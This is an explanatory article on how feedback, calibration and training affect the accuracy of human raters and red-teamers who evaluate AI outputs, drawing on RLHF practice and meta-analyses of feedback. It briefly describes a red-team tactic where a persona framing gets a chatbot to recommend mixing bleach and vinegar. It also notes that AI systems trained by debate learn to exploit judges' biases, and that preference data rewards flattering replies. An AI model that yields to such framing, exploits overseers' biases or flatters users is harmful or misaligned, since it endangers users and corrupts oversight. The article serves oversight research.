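# Which kinds of feedback improve human raters and red-teamers in AI oversight

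## What do raters and red-teamers do, and what feedback can they be given?

Companies that build AI systems depend on raters and red-teamers to learn how those systems behave. Raters label, compare or grade a system's outputs, either to supply training material or to measure a finished model. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system fail so that its developers can record the failure and fix it. The jobs vary a good deal. One journalist interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* checked AI-generated videos for Meta, looking for visual glitches and inappropriate content. Another, at xAI, traced how the chatbot Grok had produced its answers and corrected fabricated facts.

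Raters and red-teamers make mistakes, and their employers can try to reduce these mistakes with a feedback intervention, which is information about a person's task performance that someone (or some software) gives them in order to change it. A feedback intervention goes to the person doing the work, unlike the "human feedback" in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which goes from people to a model that is trained on their judgments of its outputs. A rater can supply thousands of these judgments without receiving any feedback on them.

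### One judgment, from instructions to model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get limescale off a shower, and the chatbot recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas. A rater who has read the instructions sees the question and reply and has to say whether the reply is harmful. The reply is polite, clear and well organised, and the rater marks it harmless.

What happens next depends on who wanted the label. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described in detail how OpenAI used such judgments to make InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions better. Each rater saw a prompt and between four and nine outputs, scored every output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions (does it give harmful advice?) and then ranked the outputs from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs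 contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine outputs yields 36 of them. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model assigns a number r to any output, and its training shrinks the quantity

−log σ(r(preferred output) − r(rejected output)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the output that the rater preferred gets a much higher number than the one the rater rejected. In the last step OpenAI trained the language model itself to produce outputs with a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. If the rater ranked the bleach reply above a duller one that suggested vinegar alone, that preference is now part of what the reward model has learned.

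In an evaluation, researchers just count the labels and report what share of the outputs were harmful. The right label can also differ between training and evaluation. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A careful rater who kept the training priorities during the evaluation would still make errors.

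Some raters now write the grading criteria as well as apply them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI, follows a worker hired through Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions that users might ask, then ideal answers, then a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told her whose model it was for or what the project was meant to achieve. A mistake in the criteria could be worse than a mistake in a label, because it affects every answer later graded against them.

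### One red-team attempt

Raters look for faults in the outputs they are given, while red-teamers look for prompts that produce a particular fault. Suppose a red-teamer is asked to get dangerous household advice from a chatbot. They first ask whether bleach and vinegar are safe together, and get a correct warning. They try again, posing as a cleaner in a hurry who wants the strongest homemade limescale remover, and the chatbot recommends the mixture. The red-teamer saves the prompts and the reply, notes the type of failure and how serious it is, and submits the record. A reviewer then decides whether the failure is real and whether anyone has reported it before. If the record passes, the developers can add it to the training data or keep it as a test for later versions.

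Feedback in this job can be as crude as whether the worker gets paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America, includes an interview with a former worker for the platform Outlier who did "adversarial probing", in effect red-teaming. The worker said that each task had a two-hour slot, and that anyone who had not broken the model by the end of it earned nothing. Under that rule, someone who carefully probed a robust model for two hours without breaking it would get the same feedback as someone who did no work.

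### Why the errors matter

A model trained on mistaken judgments learns the mistakes. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), noisy judgments can significantly harm the finished model. Errors that most raters share are worse than scattered ones, because scattered errors tend to cancel out over many labels, as when one tired rater wrongly prefers the bleach reply and the next wrongly rejects a good one.

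*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the arithmetic for how biased labels affect a trained model. Let p be the probability that an unbiased rater prefers one reply to another. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose preference has shifted by δ, the probability in the pooled data becomes p + fδ, however many labels the company buys. For example, if a fifth of the labels come from raters whose preference has shifted by 15 percentage points, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the favoured reply 0.12 higher than the other. Training against that reward model multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple.

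Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk were writing about raters under psychological strain, and they offer this as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured f or δ in a real pipeline. But the same calculation applies to any bias that raters share, and there is evidence of at least one. They cite an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that replies matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. This implies that shared blind spots deserve more effort from feedback designers than random slips do. They are also harder to find, because raters who all make the same mistake agree with each other.

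### What to tell the rater about the bleach reply

Suppose the bleach reply was a gold item, a task that the employer mixes into ordinary work to check the rater against a reference answer. The reference answer is whatever the employer treats as correct, though people dispute whose answer it should be. Here it is "harmful", so the employer knows that the rater got it wrong and can tell the rater so in quite different ways.

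With correctness feedback, a rater learns whether their judgment of an item matched the reference answer, for example that they marked a reply harmless when the reference answer is harmful. The rater then knows which judgment was wrong but has to work out why alone.

If the feedback is a score, the rater learns at the end of the week that they got 94 of 100 gold items right and rank 31st of 80. The bleach reply is one of the six they got wrong, but they have no way of knowing that.

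Calibration feedback tells raters how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and it has its own measures. If a rater was 95% sure that the bleach reply was harmless, the employer can tell them that only 80% of the labels they were 95% sure of were right. The rater can learn from this to be less confident, without learning anything about bleach.

Corrective guidance explains the error and what to do about it. For example, a reviewer might tell a rater who missed the danger in a well-written reply about mixing bleach and vinegar that the mixture releases chlorine gas, that replies should be judged by what would happen to a person who followed them, and that the rater should look up any chemical mixture they don't recognise. This form of feedback contains the most information and takes the most work, because somebody competent has to read the item and work out what went wrong.

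All of these come after the judgment, unlike help given during the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, required annotators to use a search engine whenever a task involved checking facts, and for programming tasks they had a language model run the code. A search would probably have corrected the bleach label, but it might not have made the rater any better at judging the next item without a search engine. Feedback on past work comes after the label has been submitted, so its benefit lies in transfer, the improvement that the rater carries over to new items once the feedback has stopped.

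In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), graduate students compared insights drawn from data charts, and the researchers checked their rankings for circles, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Raters who produced one had to redo the sequence. This check needs no reference answer because a circular ranking contradicts itself, but it doesn't catch raters who are consistently wrong.

### Counting the errors

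The choice of what to count in a score matters most when failures are rare. For example, if 10 of 100 outputs are harmful, a rater might catch 6 of them and wrongly flag 2 harmless ones.

| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Really harmless | 2 | 88 | 90 |

Accuracy is the share of all judgments that match the reference answers, here (6 + 88)/100, or 94%. The hit rate is the share of harmful outputs that the rater flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the rater flags, here 2 of 90, or about 2%.

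A rater who flags nothing at all, perhaps without reading, still scores 90% for accuracy. Their hit rate is zero. Cohen's kappa, a measure named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, deals with this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The first rater flags 8% of outputs and the reference answers flag 10%. If the two were unrelated, they would both flag an output 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8% of the time and both pass it 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 83.6%. Observed agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or about 0.63. For the rater who flags nothing, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

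Kappa alone isn't enough to choose between raters. A third rater might catch all 10 harmful outputs but wrongly flag 10 harmless ones. Their accuracy would be 90%, the same as that of the rater who flagged nothing, and their kappa would be about 0.62, slightly below the first rater's. Of the three, only this rater would let no harmful output through, which probably makes them the best one to hire if a second person reviews the flagged outputs. An employer who reported only accuracy would nudge this rater to flag less.

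Even these measures are only partly available for red-teamers. Calculating a hit rate requires a full list of the ways a model can fail, and nobody has one.

### Screening, coaching and current practice

The case for studying the people as well as the models goes back at least to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). Its main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue about a question and a human judge picks the winner. The systems learn whatever convinces the judge, so a good judge pushes them towards honesty, while a judge with exploitable biases teaches them to exploit those biases. Irving and Askell suspected that the method might fail if judges fall below some threshold of ability, and they did not know whether people are above it. They asked whether practice, peer review or formal training could produce better judges, and whether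 a judge's skill in one field carries over to another. They were hopeful because brief training in probability had improved people's forecasts for a year or two afterwards. They noted that improvement in judging is hard to measure because the judgments that matter most have no answer key, so they suggested beginning with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not.

Three years later, InstructGPT recorded what a developer did in practice, which was mainly to select people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The researchers labeled a set of texts for sensitive content and ranked a set of outputs, and looked for candidates who agreed with them, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. They also graded the candidates' own written answers to delicate prompts, and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they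 felt able to judge. Those hired went through onboarding and could ask the researchers about edge cases in a shared chat room, which is the simplest form of help during the task. The researchers rewrote the instructions as they found points of confusion.

The hired raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree about half the time, so this is a kappa of roughly 0.45, ignoring ties. A separate group who had skipped the screening agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Raters can agree with each other and still depart from what the researchers wanted, so the higher figure isn't evidence that screening made raters worse. It does mean that agreement among raters is a poor measure of what the screening selected for. Everyone hired for the training data got the onboarding and the chat room, so we can't tell from these figures whether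 either made anyone more accurate.

Not every developer wanted raters to conform to the researchers' judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's raters, who stood in for the researchers, with the crowd workers in Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, who were mostly left to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Anthropic did not filter workers on agreement, though it banned a few whose data was very poor. Telling workers whether their ratings are correct fits awkwardly with letting them interpret the criteria themselves.

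Research teams in 2025 and 2026 have tended to coach raters before the main task begins. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of how safely AI tutors behave, annotators read the guidelines, studied three worked examples for each of 11 categories of risk, labeled a pilot set of 15 or 30 items and discussed their disagreements. Only those who matched at least 80% of the pilot's reference labels went on to the main task. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), on advice from language models, uses a lighter version in which two raters score the same 10 responses, discuss any gap of two or more points on a 0-to-3 scale, and receive no grade.

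Once the main work begins, checking can continue without teaching the rater much. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which had people assess AI comments on fiction, checked agreement and working speed after every batch and graded the outliers by hand. It discarded the labels of annotators who failed and had other people redo them, about 360 responses in all. This protects the dataset, but it would count as feedback only if the annotators who failed found out what they had got wrong.

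What commercial vendors tell their raters is harder to establish, and much of the public evidence comes from workers. The Communications Workers of America surveyed 160 workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 14% said the metrics they had to meet were completely clear, 50% called them somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear. Some workers said their rejected work came back with no explanation. That gives them less information than being told whether a single label was correct, because a task may contain many judgments. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a union helped run the survey and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer it.

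Raters may also have a chatbot do their labeling, a problem InstructGPT's designers did not have to think much about. In September 2026, *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses thousands of contractors to improve its models, and that several had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. If a chatbot supplied the label, a careful explanation of why it was wrong goes to someone who never made the judgment.

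## How much does feedback help in general, and why does it sometimes make people worse?

Most research on feedback concerns tasks unlike rating AI outputs, such as pupils learning arithmetic, volunteers solving laboratory puzzles, or doctors deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic. Employers of raters can still learn from this research because there is a lot of it and it shows how often well-meant feedback fails.

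The best-known synthesis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. It covers 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who did not, with 23,663 observations in all. Feedback improved performance on average, as psychologists had generally assumed, with an effect size of 0.41. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people who received feedback did worse.

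### What an effect size of 0.41 looks like

An effect size (d) is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, a measure of how much those scores vary. Suppose raters without feedback get 80% of their gold items right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An effect size of 0.41 then means that raters with feedback average about 82%.

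If the scores follow a bell curve, the average rater with feedback beats 66% of the raters without it, compared with 50% if feedback did nothing. If we pick one rater at random from each group, the one with feedback scores higher about 61% of the time. The two groups overlap so much that a manager could not tell from a single rater's scores whether the feedback was working. But over a million labels, a gain of two percentage points means about 20,000 fewer mistakes, provided the gold items are about as hard as the ordinary ones.

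### How much the results vary

An average of 0.41 could in principle come from 607 comparisons that all found something close to 0.41. The share of negative results rules that out, and it also gives a rough idea of the spread. Suppose the effects follow a bell curve centred on 0.41, with a third of them below zero. On any bell curve, the lowest third begins 0.43 standard deviations below the centre. Zero must therefore lie 0.43 standard deviations below 0.41, which gives

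standard deviation = 0.41 / 0.43 ≈ 0.95.

That is more than twice the average effect. With a spread this wide, about one comparison in six would show a benefit larger than 1.36, and about one in six would show a harmful effect below −0.54.

Some of this spread is sampling error. Even if feedback had exactly the same effect everywhere, small studies would get different answers because they happened to recruit different people. For a comparison of n people split into two equal groups, the variance that comes from sampling (the square of its standard deviation) is roughly

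4/n + d²/(2n).

The pooled comparisons had an average of 23,663/607, or about 39, observations each. With n = 39 and d = 0.41, the formula gives a sampling variance of 0.105. The total variance is 0.95², or about 0.91, so sampling error would account for about 12% of it. This is probably too low, because many of the studies may be much smaller than the average. But even if we assume only 20 people per comparison, sampling error explains less than a quarter of the variance. Removing sampling error lowers the estimated share of comparisons in which feedback really did harm from 33% to about 31 or 32%.

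These figures assume a bell curve, chosen for convenience, and treat the 607 comparisons as independent. The comparisons came from 131 studies, so each study supplied between four and five on average, and a laboratory that specialised in harsh feedback could have a large effect on the total. Still, chance is clearly not the main reason feedback so often hurt.

The "third" is also a share of comparisons, not of people. Within a comparison, some people may have got worse even though the average improved, or the reverse.

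### Feedback intervention theory

Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory as an explanation. It builds on control theory, in which people compare how things are with how they should be and act to close the gap. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes the same process in doctors. A doctor who receives a report on their own practice first decides whether they are satisfied with it, and if they are, they carry on as before.

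Suppose the rater who marked the bleach-and-vinegar reply harmless learns at the end of the week that they got 94 of 100 gold items right. That score leaves a gap to close if they expected 98, but not if they expected 90.

But a rater has many standards, and they form a hierarchy. The top standards are about the self, such as being a competent person or keeping a job. The middle one is doing this task well. The bottom ones are about the details of the task, such as looking up any chemical mixture that a reply recommends. People can't attend to all of these at once, and they act only on the gaps they attend to. Their attention is usually near the middle. According to the theory, feedback moves it, and the effect on performance depends on where it goes.

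If attention stays on motivation for the task, the rater can close the gap by trying harder, deciding that 94 is good enough, giving up on the target, or concluding that the reference answers are wrong. Only trying harder improves the labels, and only if lack of effort was the problem. A rater who doesn't know that mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine can read the reply three times and still pass it.

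Feedback may instead shift the rater's attention down to the details of the task. The rater then learns by forming hypotheses about what went wrong, but poor feedback can lead them to the wrong ones. A rater who hears only that "harmless" was the wrong label for the bleach reply might decide that the employer dislikes all cleaning advice, and start flagging replies that recommend vinegar alone. Attention to detail can also disrupt a skill that has become automatic, as when a pianist starts thinking about individual fingers.

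When feedback shifts a rater's attention from the task to themselves, they begin to wonder whether they are bad at the job or whether the platform is about to drop them. These worries may do little harm on a simple task that needs only effort, but they leave the rater with less attention for catching a subtle error in a long reply. The rater may also put their energy into something else that makes them feel more competent.

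The attention account would explain one of the less intuitive results in the meta-analysis, that positive and negative feedback did not differ in their average effect. "You're one of our most talented raters" and "you're one of our weakest" are both about the rater rather than the task. If feedback worked mainly as reward and punishment, or mainly by pointing out shortfalls, we might expect it to matter a good deal whether the message was positive or negative.

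The theory's obvious weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact, because one can always conclude that attention went to the task if feedback helped and to the self if it hurt. To test the theory, Kluger and DeNisi had to predict in advance which kinds of message would do better, so they sorted the comparisons by features of the message and the task. They had to infer from those features where people's attention went. They called the theory preliminary and said the role of the task was still poorly understood.

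### Which kinds of feedback did better

A moderator is a feature associated with larger or smaller effects. The table gives the average effect size in Kluger and DeNisi for comparisons with and without each moderator.

| Feature of the feedback or task | Average d with it | Average d without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Reports change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
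| Contains praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Is meant to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Poses a serious threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Comes with a difficult goal | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Concerns a very complex task | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Most of this fits the theory. Feedback that gave the correct solution, which directs attention to the task, worked better. Feedback that contained praise or threats, which direct attention to the person, did little good. Discouraging feedback was the only kind in the table that did harm on average. Negative feedback in general could still be no worse than positive feedback, because telling someone that they got an answer wrong need not discourage them.

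Giving raters the correct answer, as well as telling them whether they were right, adds more information when there were more possible answers. When a rater chooses between two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", telling them they were wrong also tells them the right answer, so the useful addition is likely to be an explanation. But the InstructGPT raters sometimes ranked nine outputs, which can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and telling a rater only that their ranking was wrong rules out just one of those orderings.

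Feedback on change compares people with their own past performance. For instance, a rater might hear that they caught seven of this week's ten harmful replies, up from five last week. This can keep their attention on the task without comparing them with anyone else, and it shows them whether their latest hypothesis is working. However, the average effect of 0.55 comes from only 50 effects, compared with 380 for feedback without this information.

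The average for complex tasks, 0.03, is practically nothing. This is the most worrying figure for AI oversight because rating has become more complex, and some of the people who now write grading criteria spend hours on a single task. Feedback may help so little on complex tasks because a short message contains too little information about a long chain of decisions. If someone takes forty steps to assess a program and gets the final verdict wrong, they can't tell from the word "incorrect" which step was wrong. If so, more detailed feedback would help, but the comparison can't establish this, since simple and complex tasks may have differed in many other ways.

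Feedback that threatens self-esteem is often discouraging as well, so the two rows partly describe the same studies. An employer who removed both the threats and the discouragement therefore shouldn't expect to gain the full sum of the two differences.

### Students and the amount of information

Later research on students supports the idea that the content of feedback matters. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, pooled 994 effects from 435 studies and found an average effect of 0.55, which fell to 0.48 when they removed 35 extreme values. Some of these were absurdly large. One, from an earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward, was an effect of 11.98 on pupils' performance in a single small experiment, which would put the average pupil with music about twelve standard deviations above the average pupil without it.

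Where they could, they also sorted the effects by how much information the feedback carried. Rewards and punishments, which carry very little, had an average effect of 0.24, and corrective feedback had an average effect of 0.46. What they called high-information feedback averaged 0.99, which means the average student who received it did better than about 84% of those who did not.

These estimates don't correspond neatly to a bonus, a correct answer and an explanation. "Corrective" feedback included right-or-wrong messages, correct answers and some guidance on how to perform better. High-information feedback also had to help students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation while they learned. An employer who explains the chemistry of bleach to a rater is giving feedback that falls between the two categories. The researchers also classified the feedback based on the studies' abstracts,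 and only 42 effects went into the high-information group.

The average is probably too high as well. Studies with a control group found an average effect of 0.42, while studies that compared students before and after feedback found 0.63. Students usually improve over a term anyway, and before-and-after studies include all of that improvement in the measured effect of feedback. Journal articles also reported larger effects than dissertations (0.49 against 0.36), and a statistical check found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the journal articles but not from the dissertations. Weak results seem to have been harder to publish.

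So the figure from controlled studies, 0.42, is safer, and it almost matches the 0.41 from 1996. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Wisniewski and colleagues reused the educational studies from the earlier meta-analysis.

Only 17% of their effects were negative, about half the earlier share. The most likely reason is that teachers usually want their students to learn, whereas some laboratory experimenters deliberately gave discouraging feedback to study its effects. Publication bias may also have lowered the share of negative results. The feedback that reduced students' motivation usually contained little information, since 86% of those interventions were rewards or punishments. A rater who gets a bonus or a warning without learning which labels earned it is getting similarly uninformative feedback.

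### Health professionals

Doctors resemble raters more closely than schoolchildren do. They make many similar judgments under time pressure, and they have guidelines for those judgments. They may also receive what medicine calls audit and feedback, in which someone compares their records over some period with the guidelines and sends them a summary.

Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) is the largest review of the practice, with 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. The recipients were physicians in 81% of the trials, which most often concerned prescribing and test ordering. In the 177 trials that compared audit and feedback with a control group on yes-or-no measures, it increased how often clinicians followed the desired practice by a mean of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median improvement was 2.7 points.

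Half of the measured outcomes improved by 2.7 points or less, and a quarter did not improve or got worse. A minority of large successes pulls the mean above this median, and the reviewers also gave more weight to larger trials. Ivers and Foy describe one such success in 25 Chinese hospitals. At monthly meetings, doctors reviewed one another's antibiotic prescriptions for children with respiratory infections, and the heaviest prescribers had to explain why they had departed from the guidelines. Within six months, prescribing fell from 82% of the children to 40%, while in the comparison hospitals it fell from 75% to 70%. The median is a better guide for an employer budgeting for rater feedback, who has no particular reason to expect an exceptional result.

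To compare these results with the psychological ones, we can convert them to the same scale. Cochrane also reported an odds ratio of 1.47, meaning that feedback multiplied the odds of a clinician following the desired practice by 1.47. A standard approximation turns an odds ratio (OR) into an effect size:

d ≈ ln(OR) × √3/π = 0.385 × 0.551 ≈ 0.21.

The figure of 0.21 is about half of Kluger and DeNisi's average. The conversion is rough, but a smaller effect is plausible because clinicians in ordinary practice are busy, already trained, and free to ignore the feedback report. Even 0.21 may overstate the effect of feedback, since most of the trials combined it with something else, usually education or reminders.

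Another trial described by Ivers and Foy suggests that such reports help less when the results are partly outside the recipients' control. In 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, researchers combined quarterly reports on each practice with outreach visits and computer support. High-risk prescribing, which doctors could change by themselves, fell from 7.2% to 5.2%. The same kind of package had no effect on goals such as controlling diabetes, which also depend on what patients do, including what they eat. Raters are in a comparable position when their instructions are ambiguous. Feedback can show them that they keep disagreeing with the reference answers, but only the employer can rewrite the instructions.

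Cochrane found larger effects when the feedback covered the individual clinician's practice instead of the whole team's, when it compared the clinician with top performers or a benchmark, and when it included a plan for what to do next. Effects were also larger when the clinician already knew the person who championed the feedback locally, and when the delivery was interactive. Clinicians who started with worse performance improved more. Comparison with the average colleague made no significant difference.

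Trials that delivered feedback repeatedly had smaller effects than trials that delivered it once. Control theory suggests the reverse, since a busy clinician would find a fourth report harder to ignore than the first. Ivers and Foy acknowledge the finding but still include regular feedback in their summary of good practice. Their decision makes more sense given how reviewers arrive at such findings.

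### Why moderator findings are weak evidence

Researchers randomly assigned clinicians to receive feedback or not, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the feedback worked. But each research team decided for its own reasons, not at random, whether to include an action plan and whether to deliver feedback once or repeatedly. Reviewers use meta-regression to compare trials that have one of these features with trials that lack it. This statistical method can adjust for some differences between the trials, but the result is still a correlation across studies.

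Suppose ten companies run trials of feedback for raters. In five of the trials, the feedback includes an action plan, and the raters start at 60% accuracy and gain 8 points. In the other five, it doesn't, and the raters start at 90% and gain 2 points. The 6-point difference could arise even if the plans did nothing, because a rater who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, and a company is more likely to write a plan when its raters are struggling.

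The Cochrane review adjusted for the starting level and for the number of other measures that accompanied the feedback. But reviewers can't adjust for what the trial reports leave out, such as whether the clinicians trusted the people who sent the data. Testing many features also turns up flukes. If a reviewer tests ten features that make no difference, each at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant.

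Trials in which clinicians began at a lower level found larger gains, but these are average gains, so they don't show that the weakest people in a team benefit most. In a low-performing team, the better members might account for all of the improvement while the weakest ignore their feedback. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is the ecological fallacy, and avoiding it matters to any employer deciding which raters to coach.

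These results can be unstable, as the findings on feedback frequency show. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* (Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2014) reported a meta-regression of 98 comparisons from the trials available at the time, in which more frequent feedback was associated with much larger effects. The estimates were 7.5 percentage points for feedback given once, 14.0 for feedback less often than monthly, 18.5 for up to monthly, and 27.6 for up to weekly, but the weekly estimate came from five comparisons. The later review, which included more trials and used a different analysis, found that repetition was associated with smaller effects.

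This could happen even if repeating feedback does no harm. Researchers may repeat feedback mainly when tackling stubborn habits, which would make repetition look ineffective. Trials of a single report may measure practice soon after the report arrives, before its effect has worn off. Clinicians may also tire of the reports. A correlation across trials can't separate these explanations.

The evidence for action plans is also less consistent than the recent review alone suggests. In the 2014 analysis, feedback with both a specific target and an action plan had the largest estimate, 23.2 points, but only four comparisons had both. Feedback with a plan but no target had an estimate of 17.2, slightly below the 18.2 for feedback with neither. Feedback with a target but no plan had the lowest estimate, 10.9, also from very few comparisons. If plans are as valuable as the recent review implies, it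 is odd that feedback with only a plan did no better than feedback with neither.

A head-to-head trial avoids most of these problems because it randomly assigns people from the same group to two versions of the feedback. Ivers and colleagues argued that researchers should stop comparing audit and feedback with no feedback in familiar settings, because they had already shown that it can work. Dozens of new comparisons since 2003 had barely changed the estimated benefit, and researchers had learned little from them about how to improve the feedback.

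Such trials have to be large, which helps explain why there are so few. A simple trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. If feedback beats no feedback by d = 0.41, detecting the difference takes about 95 people per group. But two versions of feedback may differ by only d = 0.1, which takes about 1,600 people per group to detect.

They can also be hard to interpret if the versions differ in more than one way. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in eight rural Kenyan hospitals, in which both groups received guidelines, training and feedback. One group got written feedback, while the other got it face to face, along with a local facilitator and supervision. After 18 months, staff in the more intensive group gave one antibiotic on the recommended once-daily schedule in 89.2% of cases, compared with 74.4% in the other group. This is respectable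 evidence for the whole package, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from giving the feedback in person.

The head-to-head trials in the Cochrane review support fewer recommendations than the meta-regression does. They favour comparing clinicians with their peers over giving no comparison, and they favour feedback that makes it easier to identify the most important problems and act on them. An employer should rely on these two recommendations more than on the meta-regression's longer list, because randomised comparisons support both.

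### Predictions for raters

None of the people in these three syntheses rated AI outputs, so anything the syntheses imply for raters is a prediction. Studies closer to AI rating, such as meta-analyses of training for people who rate job performance, could overturn some of what follows.

Feedback will probably help raters modestly overall. If it works as well as it did for clinicians (d of about 0.2) or for the people in Kluger and DeNisi's studies (about 0.4), raters whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points would gain between one and two points. Some feedback programmes will probably make their raters worse. An employer can tell whether its programme helps only by keeping a comparison group without the new feedback, because raters also improve with practice.

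A second prediction is that an explanation of the bleach error will improve later labels more than a weekly score of 94 out of 100. The explanation keeps attention on the task and contains something the rater didn't know. The advantage should be largest when the error came from missing knowledge, and small when the rater knew about chlorine but clicked too fast. It should also grow with the complexity of the task, since a score gives little help in finding one bad step among forty. This last part goes beyond the evidence, which shows only that feedback did poorly on complex tasks, not that detailed feedback would do better.

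Praise or warnings alone should do little for accuracy. Employers can still be courteous, since a courteous message can be specific, and the poor results for praise come from feedback that drew attention to the person. "You caught the dosage error because you checked the units" might work quite differently from "great work this week", although the studies pooled in 1996 don't compare the two.

Employers should also see larger gains on the kinds of item that raters judge badly. If a group of raters spots 98% of insults but only 60% of dangerous chemical advice, feedback has far more room to improve their accuracy on the chemical advice. This prediction is about kinds of item and doesn't imply that the weakest individual raters will gain the most.

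The evidence on comparing raters with each other is mixed. Under feedback intervention theory, ranking people should do harm because it draws their attention to themselves, but clinicians improved more when they could see how top performers were doing. The difference may depend on the consequences of the comparison. Ivers and Foy describe audit and feedback as meant to support professionals without explicit rewards, and a doctor who gets a disappointing report will normally keep their job. Ivers and Foy also warn that clinicians may disengage when they see the feedback as a threat to their identity. Many raters have far less security than doctors, so comparing them with the best raters should help only where it shows them what is achievable, and is more likely to backfire where a ranking decides their pay.

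Doctors and raters also often make mistakes for different reasons, which weakens every prediction drawn from medicine. A doctor who overprescribes antibiotics often knows the guideline but has fallen into a habit or is giving in to a worried parent. A reminder that their prescribing departs from the guideline can be enough to change it. The rater who passed the bleach reply was not aware of doing anything wrong. A report that reminds people of what they already know may therefore work well on doctors and poorly on raters, who more often err because they fail to notice a problem.

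The two analyses of clinicians contradict each other on how often to give feedback, so there is no sound basis for predicting what schedule would work best for raters. An employer could test this by randomly assigning some raters to weekly reports and others to monthly ones, then comparing the two groups on new gold items after the reports have stopped. Waiting until then matters because many of the studies behind these averages measured performance while people were still receiving feedback. A rater who checks every chemical mixture because a report is due on Friday may no longer do so once the reports end.

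## Do worked examples and practice ratings make raters more accurate?

Grading an employee's performance is much like rating an AI's output, because both involve judging work against several criteria and scoring each one. Psychologists have been training people to grade employees since the 1970s. The method with the best record is frame-of-reference training, which teaches all raters the same standard for good, average and poor work.

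### A 45-minute session

*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) combined four studies that used the same version of the training. The 471 participants, all students, watched videos of executives playing a sales manager in a meeting with a subordinate and rated each executive on analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and interpersonal sensitivity.

In the trained group, a trainer read out the definition of each dimension and the descriptions of points on the scale, then discussed what a manager might do to earn a high or low score. The students watched a practice video of someone who was good at some things and bad at others, rated it, and discussed their ratings as a group. The trainer then told them what score the person should have received on each dimension and why. The control group also spent 45 minutes in training, hearing the definitions and watching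 a general video about assessing performance. Everyone then rated two new videos without feedback.

The training helped students most when they rated the executive who performed badly. This is encouraging for AI oversight, where missing a bad reply usually does more harm than underrating a good one. But the students rated only one weak executive and one strong one, so the result might come from something peculiar to those two videos.

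The "correct" scores came from three graduate students with about three years' experience each, who rated the videos separately and then agreed on final scores. Accuracy in this research means closeness to the scores of a small panel like this one. Gorman and colleagues acknowledge that experts often disagree and that researchers define true scores in different ways.

### How much it helps

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the early studies and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by d = 0.83. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than four times as many studies and found d = 0.50. If untrained raters get 80% of their gold items right, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, trained raters would get about 84% right by the older estimate and 82.5% by the newer one.

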